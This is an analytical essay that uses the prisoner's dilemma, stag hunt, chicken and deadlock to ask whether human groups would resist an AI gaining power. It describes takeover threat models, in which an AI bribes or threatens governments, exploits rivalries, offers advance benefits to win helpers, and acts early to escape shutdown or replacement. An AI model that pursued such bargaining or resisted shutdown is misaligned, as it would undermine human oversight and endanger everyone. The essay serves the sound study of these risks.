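# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes human resistance to an AI that is gaining power

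## The choice people would face and the three games

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which such a system, or many of them acting together, gains lasting control over human society. As long as the world's factories, power plants and armies depend on human labour, an AI would find it hard to take control alone. It would need some people to help and many others to do nothing. It could offer both groups money, technology, influence, or a promise of safety once it was in charge. A person, firm or state that received such an offer could accept it or join others in resisting. How well either choice turned out would depend on what everyone else chose.

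Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another in this way. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are three of its best-known games, and any of them might describe the situation. In all three, everyone would be better off if all resisted than if all helped the AI, but they may still fail to resist. The games differ in why people fail and in what would prevent it. Researchers have written a great deal about the games but rather little about which one fits this case.

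### An offer that others might accept

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, how an AI takeover could happen. Much of Shulman's answer was about timing. If the AIs wait, people who think all is well keep building a huge robotic industry and an automated military, and the machines take over by no longer following orders. Nobody has to pick a side, because by then human choices hardly matter. But some AIs might move earlier, for instance because they expect newer systems to replace them or because they risk discovery while they wait. Those AIs would still depend on people and would have to bargain with them.

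In Shulman's account, the AI exploits existing rivalries when it bargains. A country that lags behind in AI might give up a lot for access to the most advanced systems, and an AI that had escaped its developers' control could offer that access in exchange for the infrastructure it needs. The country could verify some of the benefits immediately, but the rest would be promises. The AI could also threaten those who refused and spare those who cooperated. And it could argue that refusing would achieve nothing because, as Shulman put it, "If you don't do it others may accept the deal." A government that refused might then face both the same AI and a rival with better technology.

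Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be stupid enough to take this bargain. Shulman replied that one might hope none would, but that the AI could argue for it. It could claim that it was not hostile to people, that keeping them alive would take few of its resources, and that its partners would be treated better afterwards. People would have trouble telling whether any of this was true. Shulman saw persuasion as one tool that an AI could combine with others, not as a magic weapon. Still, Shulman thought it plausible that human factions, each trying to do the best for itself, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity, and cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent.

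AI systems in late 2026 probably could not attempt this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of safeguards or training. The first reason will weaken as the models improve.

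### Players, choices and payoffs

A game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In the smallest case, the players are two groups, A and B, such as two governments or two companies, and each has received an offer from the AI. Each group can either resist or side with the AI. To resist is to take a costly part in stopping the AI from gaining control. To side with the AI is to help it knowingly, in return for a reward or for safety, which game theorists would call defection. A real group could also stay out, neither resisting nor helping, but the games are easier to understand without that option for now.

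A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the player's own lights. It takes in everything the player cares about, so a government's payoff might include its survival, its citizens' lives, its wealth and its conscience. Four letters are enough to label the payoffs to group A:

| | B resists | B sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | R | S |
| **A sides with the AI** | T | P |

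The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Here, R is what a group gets when both resist. It doesn't include the reward that the AI offers, which is part of T and P. The four numbers depend on the odds of stopping the AI, what a group loses by trying, and the size of the offer, but their order is enough to tell the games apart.

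Group B has the same four payoffs with the roles reversed, so the game is symmetric. Real groups differ in strength and in what an AI could give them. But in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models advise people in high-stakes games, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend starting with symmetric games, arguing that unequal ones mix up the strategic problem with differences of role.

A choice is dominant if it is better for a player whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Cobben and colleagues define it using best responses. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most, given what the other has chosen, and a pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. An equilibrium may be bad for everybody, because the definition requires only that no player can do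 better by changing alone.

Reading down a column of the table shows A's best response to one of B's choices. A compares R with T if B resists, and S with P if B sides with the AI. B does the same for each of A's choices. A cell is an equilibrium if both groups are making their best response.

### The prisoners, the hunters and the drivers

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and can prove only a minor charge against them. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other gets the longest sentence. If both testify, both get a long sentence, though not the longest. If both stay silent, both get a short one.

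In the prisoner's dilemma, staying silent corresponds to resisting the AI, and testifying corresponds to siding with it. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. In the table, 4 is a group's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's rank is listed before B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B resists | B sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A sides with the AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

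If B resists, A gets 4 by siding with the AI and 3 by resisting. If B sides with the AI, A gets 2 by siding and 1 by resisting. Siding is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to side with the AI and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if both resisted. A government would take the AI's offer even if it were certain that the other government would refuse.

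The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters can catch a deer only if every one of them stays at his post. A hare runs past, and Rousseau had no doubt that a hunter who could reach it would go after it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers on the story. A share of the deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, and hunting deer alone brings 0. Skyrms also allowed for a slightly different version, in which a hare hunter does a little better when the other is after the deer, since nobody then competes for the hare. Ranks from 4 to 1 fit that version, with R > T > P > S:

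| Stag hunt | B resists | B sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A sides with the AI** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice is dominant here, because A does best to resist if B resists (4 against 3) and to side with the AI if B does (2 against 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both groups resist and one where both side with the AI, and both groups prefer the first. The game is a stag hunt as long as R > T, P > S and R > P, so the order of T and P doesn't matter. Siding with the AI while the other group resists (T) could well be worse than siding together (P), for instance if the resisters win and punish the AI's helpers.

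Two groups that would both rather resist together can still fail to do so, because each risks resisting alone. With Skyrms's numbers, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt deer or hare expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 from the deer and a certain 3 from the hare, and so takes the hare without any greed or ill will. Anyone who expects the worst does the same. Skyrms sees the prisoner's dilemma as a conflict between what is rational for one person and what benefits both. In the stag hunt, the conflict is between mutual benefit and personal risk, and people need some trust to reach the better outcome. Economists also call the stag hunt the assurance game, following a 1967 article by Amartya Sen.

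Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other. If one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Swerving corresponds to resisting the AI, even though it looks like giving in, because the driver who swerves accepts a loss that saves both from the crash. The crash corresponds to both groups siding with the AI, which leaves nobody to stop it. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

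| Chicken | B resists | B sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A sides with the AI** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B resists, A would rather leave the resisting to B than join in (4 against 3). But if B sides with the AI, A would rather resist alone than let the AI win (2 against 1). There are two equilibria in which one group resists and the other does not, and each group prefers the one in which the other resists. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each group in effect leaves its choice to chance, so it can happen that neither resists.

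The three games rank the outcomes in similar orders. Swapping the two best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, gives the stag hunt in the table above, and swapping the two worst gives chicken. A modest change in how a group ranks two outcomes is therefore enough to put it in a different game.

### Two comparisons that sort the games

A group's best response depends only on comparisons within a column, so we can mostly identify the game by asking a group whether it would resist if the other did (R against T) and whether it would resist if the other did not (S against P).

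| | Would side with the AI if the other did (P > S) | Would resist even if the other sided (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| **Would resist if the other did (R > T)** | Stag hunt | Resisting is dominant |
| **Would side with the AI even if the other resisted (T > R)** | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Chicken |

In the lower left cell, siding with the AI is dominant, and the game depends on a third comparison, between R and P. If R is greater than P, both groups side with the AI but would do better by resisting together, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If P is greater than R, both groups prefer the outcome where they both side with the AI to the one where they both resist. The standard game of this kind is deadlock, with the order T > P > R > S. Cobben and colleagues describe deadlock as having one equilibrium, which cannot be improved for one player without harming the other, so there is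 no dilemma.

But it disappears only by the groups' own estimate. A group might rank P above R because it believes the AI's promise of good treatment, or because it thinks resistance is hopeless and ruinous. If the promise is false, the group has misjudged P, and what it sees as deadlock may be a prisoner's dilemma. This mistake is plausible because, as Shulman points out, people would struggle to tell true promises from false ones.

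Deadlock gets less attention than the three famous games, but it is not an unusual case. If no two of the four payoffs are equal, there are 24 possible orders, six for each cell of the table. Of the six in which siding is dominant, one is the prisoner's dilemma, and in the other five both groups would rather side together than resist together. These counts don't show how likely each order is in practice. Whether R or P is larger also matters in the upper left cell, where three of the six orders have P above R. Those three have the same two equilibria as the stag hunt, but both groups prefer the one in which they help the AI. Chicken in its usual form also requires R to be greater than S, meaning that a group that resists does better if the other group resists too.

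In the remaining cell, the upper right, resisting is dominant. A group would be there if the AI had little to offer it, if it expected the AI to betray its helpers, or if it found helping the AI intolerable. Cobben and colleagues call the standard game of this type No Conflict and use it only to check that the AI models they test can get an easy case right. Everybody resists, so no problem of cooperation arises, though the resistance can still fail.

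As a reason to accept the deal, Shulman's line about others accepting it amounts to the claim that P is greater than S, meaning that if others are going to help the AI anyway, it is better to be among those it rewards. That rules out chicken, where learning that others had accepted would be a reason to refuse. But it leaves open whether a government would still accept if it knew that everyone else would refuse. A government that would accept even then is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, while one that accepts only because it expects others to is in a stag hunt, provided that it would rather everyone resisted than everyone sided with the AI. Shulman did use the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" in the interview, but he was describing the distrust between great powers racing each other to build AI, not the choice of whether to help an AI take over.

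A verbal description of a danger seldom settles which game it is. To build their test, Cobben and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 to go through 1,612 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. The model classified 604 of them as involving real strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of these to the games that could fit it, about three per risk on average. There were 501 matches with the prisoner's dilemma, 485 with the stag hunt and 386 with chicken, so at least 382 of the 604 risks must have been matched with both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The researchers had instructed the model to match generously, which inflates the overlap, and the catalogue is not specifically about human resistance to an AI. Even so, the overlap is a reason to choose a game by its payoffs rather than by whether its story sounds right.

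### What depends on the answer

Suppose each group receives convincing news that the other will resist. In a stag hunt, this is enough to make both resist. In a prisoner's dilemma, it changes nothing, because each group does better by siding with the AI whatever the other does. In chicken, a group that had been ready to resist can now leave the job to the other, and if both reason like this, nobody resists.

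In a stag hunt, people need reassurance, meaning anything that gives them good reason to expect others to resist but leaves their payoffs unchanged. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need enforcement, meaning penalties or rewards, imposed by people, that make siding with the AI less attractive. In chicken, the groups need a burden-sharing agreement on who resists and how the others compensate them. Deadlock is harder to solve than any of these. Reassurance doesn't help groups that don't want to resist together, and they have no reason to set up penalties against themselves. Either someone outside the game must change their payoffs, or the groups must change their minds about what the AI's promises are worth.

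## Naming the players and working out their payoffs

To find out which game people are in, we have to name the players and estimate what each outcome is worth to them. Naming the players matters because people use the same games to describe at least three contests around advanced AI. Humans may come into conflict with an AI, states and companies race each other to build one, and human groups may have to choose whether to resist an AI that is already gaining power. If we showed that one of these contests is a prisoner's dilemma, we would still learn little about the other two.

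### Humans against the AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a conflict between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking could mean shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking full control of them. For AIs, it means anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

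Salib and Goldstein base their payoffs on an argument about property. A company owns its AI and gains nothing from the time the AI spends on its own goals, so the company will want to replace or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein also assume that attacking is better than being attacked, and that two attackers destroy more than one does. They grant that an assurance game or chicken could describe the conflict instead. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to resolve, so their model is as much a worst case as a prediction.

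The model treats all of humanity as one player, much as theorists of war treat a state. Salib and Goldstein justify this by arguing that law coordinates people. Judges, police and soldiers enforce an owner's rights by default, and anyone who refuses to go along risks a penalty. If an AI resisted being shut down, Salib and Goldstein expect that most people, including governments, would side with the company that owns it. That may well be right for a small incident. But an AI that could offer governments wealth and safety would give them a reason to switch sides, and we can't use a model with a single human player to predict whether they would. Salib and Goldstein's own account gives one reason to doubt that people would stay united, which is that the company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, while the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to help the company.

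Saklakov (2026) arrives at a different game in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p per period. The AI can instead seize control, which reduces its total reward by C. Saklakov assumes that seizing control always succeeds. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is slightly below 1. Seizing control is then worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, and staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these are 99 − C and about 50.25, so the AI gains by taking over if C is below 48.75.

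Saklakov then adds a human authority, which can trust the AI or try to disable it first, and calls the result an assurance game or a security dilemma (where the steps one side takes for its own safety threaten the other). There is a peaceful equilibrium only if the AI would be worse off taking over. If it would gain, it will fight an authority that trusts it, and an authority that knows this won't trust it. So the assurance label fits only the first case. The authority is again a single player, so the model can represent divisions among humans only through p and C. For example, a government that had accepted the AI's offer would not shut it down, and might make a takeover easier.

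In both models, "cooperate" or a similar word means leaving the other side in peace. Among humans facing a hostile AI, cooperating means resisting it together. A government that made a separate peace with the AI would therefore be cooperating in the contest between humans and AI, but could be defecting in the one among humans. The two contests also need different remedies. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs would both gain more from trade than from war. This could make an AI less inclined to attempt a takeover, but it wouldn't help two governments trust each other if an AI attempted one anyway.

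### States and companies racing each other

In the race to build advanced AI, the players are rivals who must decide how much caution to give up for speed, and none of them has to knowingly side with an AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that want to be first to build AI able to replace human thinking at most tasks. Each can develop it at a baseline pace or accelerate. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than ½. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs, to represent disasters such as losing control of the AI.

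Let G be how much better it is to come first than second, and D the shared loss. If the other country is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by ½ − x, which is worth (½ − x)G, but brings the loss D. If the other is already accelerating, both will bear D anyway, so accelerating is always better. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (½ − x)G is greater than D. If it is smaller, there are two equilibria, one in which both are cautious and one in which both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. For example, with made-up values of 0.2 for x and 100 for G, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once D exceeds 30.

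*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, classifies the race by the chance of doom, meaning that a misaligned AI ruins everything for everybody. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, doom −9 and a mutual pause 0. Building alone then has an expected value of 1 − 10p, where p is the chance of doom, so it beats the pause only if p is below 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. Each side would rather pause if the other does, but if the other will build regardless, the danger is there anyway and it is better to have a chance of winning. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer.

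By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The disagreement is mostly about the assumed payoffs and risks. Someone who thinks the prize is huge and disaster unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who fears disaster more will see a stag hunt.

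A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* asked whose payoffs should count. For one person in power, getting superhuman AI soon could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so that person might accept a gamble that most citizens would refuse. Leaders' and citizens' payoffs could also differ when an AI makes offers. In Patel's interview, Shulman pointed out that an AI could threaten or reward individual leaders as well as whole nations. If a president decides alone, the president is the player, and a payoff table for the country will be misleading.

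The race to build AI affects whether people later resist an AI, since years of rivalry make partners harder to trust. But two countries could be in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to build AI and still be in a stag hunt over whether to resist one that had escaped control.

### Payoffs among the humans

The players are two human groups, A and B, each of which controls something that could help stop the AI or help it win. A government is the player if it can command its companies; otherwise each company is a separate player. The AI is not a player, but its strength, offers and threats are the conditions under which the two groups choose.

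Researchers have not settled on a payoff model for this contest, so the one below is a simple illustration. Stopping the AI is worth V to each group. If the AI wins, it gives a reward b to a group that sided with it and inflicts a loss c on a group that resisted. If the AI loses, people impose a penalty e on a group that sided with it. The chance of stopping the AI is q0 if neither group resists, q1 if one does and q2 if both do. A group's payoff is zero if the AI wins and neither rewards nor punishes it.

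| Payoff to A | A's choice | B's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | Resists | Resists | q2·V − (1 − q2)·c |
| **T** | Sides with the AI | Resists | q1·(V − e) + (1 − q1)·b |
| **S** | Resists | Sides with the AI | q1·V − (1 − q1)·c |
| **P** | Sides with the AI | Sides with the AI | q0·(V − e) + (1 − q0)·b |

Each line combines what A gets if the AI loses with what it gets if the AI wins. V appears in all four lines because everyone benefits if the AI loses, including a group that helped it. A group that sides with the AI can hope to get b if the AI wins and V, minus any penalty, if the other group stops it.

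Subtracting one line from another gives the two comparisons that sort the games:

R − T = (q2 − q1)·V + q1·e − (1 − q1)·b − (1 − q2)·c

S − P = (q1 − q0)·V + q0·e − (1 − q0)·b − (1 − q1)·c

The two formulas have the same structure. The first term is how much A improves the odds of success, times the value of success. The second is the penalty A avoids by not siding with the AI, which matters only if the AI loses. The third is the reward A gives up, and the fourth is the loss A suffers if it resists and the AI wins anyway. If A's effort barely changes the odds, the first term is small even when V is large, so a large V doesn't guarantee that anyone will resist.

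Resistance could also cost a group something even if it succeeds, such as the income from data centres the group shuts down. This would lower R and S by the same amount and make resisting less attractive in both comparisons. The formulas omit this cost for simplicity.

T − P equals (q1 − q0)·(V − e − b). If a lone resister improves the odds of stopping the AI, T is greater than P exactly when V − e is greater than b, which means that a group that has sided with the AI would still prefer it to lose. T is always greater than P in a prisoner's dilemma, so in this model every helper in that game wants somebody else to stop the AI.

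If a lone resister has no effect on the odds, a group that sides with the AI gets the same payoff whether or not the other resists, so T equals P. The game then can't be a prisoner's dilemma, which requires R to be lower than T and higher than P. If the groups prefer resisting together to siding together, they also prefer it to siding while the other resists. They are then in a stag hunt, provided that resisting alone is worse than siding with the AI.

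### Four cases

Let V be 10 and c be 4. Suppose nobody punishes the AI's helpers, so e is 0, and the AI is certain to win if neither group resists, so q0 is 0. Changing only the other odds and the reward can produce four different games. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| q1 | q2 | b | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
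| 0.35 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2 | 0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 2 | 5.8 | Chicken |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 8 | −2.6 | Deadlock |

The stag hunt arises because the groups need each other to stop the AI. For example, each might host half of the computers on which the AI runs, so that it could move to the other half if only one group shut it down. One group resisting alone stops the AI 10% of the time, and both together stop it 80% of the time. If B resists, A gets 7.2 by resisting too and 2.8 by taking the reward. If B sides with the AI, A loses 2.6 on average by resisting and gains 2 by siding with it.

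In the prisoner's dilemma, the first group to resist adds 35 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 25. Both contributions help, but each group loses more by resisting than it gains. If B resists, A's help would raise the chance of success from 35% to 60%, which is worth 2.5 to A. But A would give up an expected reward of 1.3 and take on an expected loss of 1.6, so it does better by 0.4 if it sides with the AI.

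In chicken, one group resisting alone has a 70% chance of success, perhaps because either group could cut off the AI's electricity. If both resist, the chance rises only to 80%. A group that expects the other to resist does slightly better by taking the AI's offer (7.6 against 7.2), but a group that expects the other to side with the AI does far better by resisting (5.8 against 2).

The deadlock differs from the stag hunt only in that the AI offers 8 instead of 2. Each group is now better off if they all side with the AI, which is worth 8, than if they all resist, which is worth 7.2.

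Resisting with a chance q of success is worth 10q − 4(1 − q), and helping an AI that is sure to win is worth 2, so the two are equal when q is 3/7, or about 43%. Much of the difference between the first three cases depends on this threshold. A group will resist alone if q1 is above it, and both groups prefer resisting together to siding together if q2 is above it. With other values, the break-even chance is (b + c)/(V + c), as long as e and q0 are 0.

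A group that expects the other to resist applies a stricter standard, because the other group might stop the AI without its help. It joins in only if q2 is greater than 3/7 + (4/7)·q1. In the stag hunt case, where q1 is 10%, q2 must be at least 49%, and it is well above that. In the prisoner's dilemma case, where q1 is 35%, q2 must be at least about 63%, but it is 60%. If it were 65%, that case would be a stag hunt too. The chicken case is just as close to a boundary, since at a q2 of 85% each group would resist whatever the other did.

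When a lone resister is weak, with q1 at 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if q2 lies between 43% and 49%. Below that range, both groups prefer to side together, and above it they are in a stag hunt. No government could estimate its chances against an advanced AI to within five percentage points. It may be possible to recognise a stag hunt when two groups plainly need each other, but hard to tell a prisoner's dilemma from the neighbouring games.

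The groups may also disagree about the odds. Suppose A thinks a lone resister has a 10% chance of succeeding and B thinks it has a 70% chance, while both think resisting together has an 80% chance. A sees a stag hunt and wants to do whatever B does, while B sees chicken and wants to do the opposite of A. If each knows the other's estimates, no pair of choices is stable, because one group always wants to switch. The two governments would need to compare their evidence about what resistance can achieve before they could agree on who should resist.

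### Would the AI keep its promise?

The reward b depends on how much the groups trust the AI. Suppose the AI promises its helpers a payoff of 8, keeps its promise with probability r, and otherwise treats them as badly as resisters, for a payoff of −4. The expected reward b is then 8r − 4(1 − r), or 12r − 4. Complete trust gives the 8 of the deadlock case, and an even chance of betrayal gives the 2 of the stag hunt case. With the same odds of 10% and 80%, the groups are in a deadlock only if they put r above about 93%. They are in a prisoner's dilemma between 91% and 93%, and in a stag hunt between about 12% and 91%. Below 12%, each group would resist whatever the other did.

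There are arguments for believing such a promise. Human societies coordinate badly and often break their word, and someone who helps a government today can't be sure that the next one will reward them. AI systems might coordinate better, and they could design their successors to honour old bargains. For example, a person living under an oppressive alien government that is building AI might reasonably help the AI, expecting some reward from it but none from the aliens, even if individual aliens meant well.

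But an AI that could commit itself so reliably would have less need to take over. If people can trust it to reward them after it has seized power, they should also be able to trust it in ordinary trade. It could sell its labour, acquire property and gain influence lawfully, and people could live well on the wealth it created. We therefore need some explanation of why an AI that can offer its helpers credible rewards would still prefer to take control by force.

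It is still risky to believe the AI, because an AI that wants peaceful coexistence would be hard to tell from one that wants control early on, when people could stop it. Either would keep its promises while humans had power over it, so a record of honest dealing from that period is weak evidence of what the AI would do after it had won. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AI and humans to be especially likely to face commitment problems, where one side can't bind itself to a deal that it will later want to break. Goldstein also expects poor information to cause conflicts, since people have trouble measuring what an AI can do and understanding how it works.

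Salib and Goldstein point out that courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. They also doubt that humans could credibly promise to go on treating AIs well, since humans would have to give something up to do so and would be tempted to take it back. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has won. The more it would have to give up to reward its helpers, the more it would gain by breaking its promise. Letting its helpers live might require it to give up very little, as Shulman argued, so a promise to do that is more believable than a promise to share power with them.

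Shulman's historical example supports the same conclusion. Local allies did most of the fighting for the Spanish against the Aztec empire, and after the conquest the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. This doesn't prove that an AI would do the same, but it suggests that helping a stronger power because of its promises is risky.

An AI could get around the distrust by giving a group some benefits in advance. The group keeps these even if the AI loses, so they add their full value to both T and P, whereas a promised reward counts only in proportion to the chance that the AI wins. Small deals are also easier to trust than large ones, because a cheated partner can stop trading. Advance benefits can therefore tempt a group that would reject the larger promise. They can also mislead the group if it takes their delivery as proof that the rest will follow.

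The threatened loss c needs the same scrutiny. Some of it comes from the fighting itself and doesn't depend on what the AI promised. The rest is punishment that the AI would have to carry out after it had won, when it might no longer gain anything from deterring people. Groups that doubt the AI will reward its friends could reasonably doubt that it will carry out this punishment too.

### Loyalty, shame and rivalry

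So far, the payoffs in the four cases include only what happens to a group. They should also include conscience, since shame at betraying an ally may change which game applies.

In the prisoner's dilemma case, T is 4.8 and R is 4.4. If a group that sides with the AI while the other resists feels guilt that lowers its payoff by 1, T falls to 3.8. P stays at 2 because when both groups side with the AI, neither has betrayed the other. The order is now R > T > P > S, which is a stag hunt, or Sen's assurance game. Each group would still gain materially by abandoning the other, but neither wants to because the guilt outweighs the gain.

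If people find it shameful to help the AI no matter what others do, the guilt lowers P as well as T. Once the guilt exceeds 1.1, siding with the AI together is worth less than the 0.9 a group gets by resisting alone, and resisting becomes dominant. Unlike loyalty to allies, which makes people resist if they expect company, a principle against helping the AI at all can make them resist alone.

Concern for the other group works in a similar way. Suppose each group adds to its own payoff a fraction w of what the other gets. In the prisoner's dilemma case, resisting together is then worth 4.4 + 4.4w to each group, and siding with the AI while the other resists is worth 4.8 + 0.9w. Once w is above about 0.11, resisting together is worth more, which turns this particular dilemma into a stag hunt. Above about 0.39, each group would resist even if the other did not.

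Rivals may instead want each other to do badly. Suppose that each of two hostile states subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt case, R drops from 7.2 to 3.6. T rises from 2.8 to 4.1, because the rival's payoff is a loss of 2.6. P becomes 1 and S becomes −4, and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. They need each other as much as before to stop the AI, but each would now take the AI's reward even if the other resists. This is one way the race to build AI could damage a later effort to resist it.

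When adding such motives, it is easy to count them twice, for instance by including patriotism in V and then adding it again as a reason to resist. It is also a mistake to choose the amount of guilt or loyalty after seeing what people did, because any choice can then be made to look rational, and naming the game doesn't help predict what people will do. It is safer to estimate the material payoffs first, and then look for separate evidence of how much people would give up for an ally or a principle. If the material game is a prisoner's dilemma but people are loyal enough to make it a stag hunt, reassurance could work even though penalties would be needed if people cared only about material payoffs.

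### Staying out

A group that stays out forgoes the AI's reward but avoids the dangers of resistance and any penalty for helping the AI. It gets V if others stop the AI and, we assume, 0 if the AI wins. We also assume for now that the odds of stopping the AI depend only on how many groups resist, so staying out hurts the resistance as much as siding with the AI does.

If the other group resists, siding with the AI beats staying out by (1 − q1)·b − q1·e. When there is no penalty and b is positive, siding is always better than staying out, so nobody would stay out in any of the four cases. In reality, many people probably would, because they distrusted the AI, feared punishment or could not bring themselves to help it. In the earlier example of a promise worth 8, the expected reward is negative if people think the chance that the AI will keep its word is below one third. Staying out is then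 better than siding, so the remaining choice is between resisting and staying out.

This second choice can be a different game. In the stag hunt case, if the other group resists, resisting is worth 7.2 and staying out is worth 1. If the other group doesn't resist, resisting is worth −2.6 and staying out is worth 0. This is still a stag hunt, with staying out in place of hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma case, resisting beats staying out by 4.4 to 3.5 if the other group resists and by 0.9 to 0 if it doesn't. The dilemma depended on the AI's reward, so without that reward both groups resist.

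The prisoner's dilemma returns if resistance has a cost that groups bear even when they win. If that cost is 1, resisting together is worth 3.4, staying out while the other resists is worth 3.5, and resisting alone is worth −0.1, against 0 if both stay out. Staying out is the dominant choice, although both groups would be better off if both resisted. Economists call this free-riding, and it doesn't require anyone to betray anyone else. An AI facing free-riders could win without paying any allies, and penalties for helping it would not persuade the free-riders to resist.

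The assumption that helping the AI does no more damage than staying out is doubtful. A group that sides with the AI may give it computers, money or soldiers, so a lone resister should have a better chance if the other group stays out. In the stag hunt case with a reward of 2, suppose the lone resister's chance of success is 10% if the other group sides with the AI but 45% if it stays out. At 45%, which is above the break-even chance of 43%, resisting alone is worth 2.3, slightly more than the AI's reward. So in some cases, persuading one group to turn down the AI's offer might be enough to get the other to resist.

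## From two groups to many people

When the players are two governments, each considers what the other will do, but a person among millions has to consider how many others will resist the AI and how many will side with it. The economist Thomas Schelling found a simple way to graph such choices. His graphs show that the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken can also occur in large groups, and that one population can face two of these games at once.

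### Two curves

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with an ice hockey player who admitted that it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Schelling assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that only the number of people making each choice matters. We can then plot the payoffs to resisting and to siding with the AI as two curves against the number of others who resist. The curves start at S and P respectively on the left, where nobody else resists, and end at R and T on the right, where everybody else does.

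The table gives made-up examples for a group of 101 people, so each person has 100 others to think about. All the curves are straight lines.

| | Nobody else resists (S, P) | All 100 others resist (R, T) | Where the curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0, 2 | 6, 8 | Nowhere |
| **Deadlock** | 0, 4 | 3, 7 | Nowhere |
| **Stag hunt** | 0, 2 | 8, 4 | Between 33 and 34 others |
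| **Chicken** | 2, 0 | 7, 10 | At 40 others |

If the siding curve is higher at every point, siding is dominant. As with two players, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma if everyone would be better off resisting together than siding together (6 against 2 in the first row), and a deadlock if not (3 against 4 in the second).

In the stag hunt, the resisting curve starts below the siding curve and then overtakes it. A person who expects 33 others to resist does slightly better by siding, but one who expects 34 does better by resisting, so either nobody or everybody ends up resisting. In chicken, the resisting curve starts higher and the siding curve overtakes it. People join the resistance when fewer than 40 others resist and drop out when more do, so the number of resisters settles near 40 and each person gets about 4. If everyone resisted, each would get 7, but any one of them could then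 get 10 by siding.

Part of a group can gain by resisting even if the rest won't join. In the stag hunt row, 27 people who resist together are better off than if everyone sided with the AI, although each would do even better by leaving the coalition. Once the coalition has 35 members, each member prefers to stay and everyone outside prefers to join.

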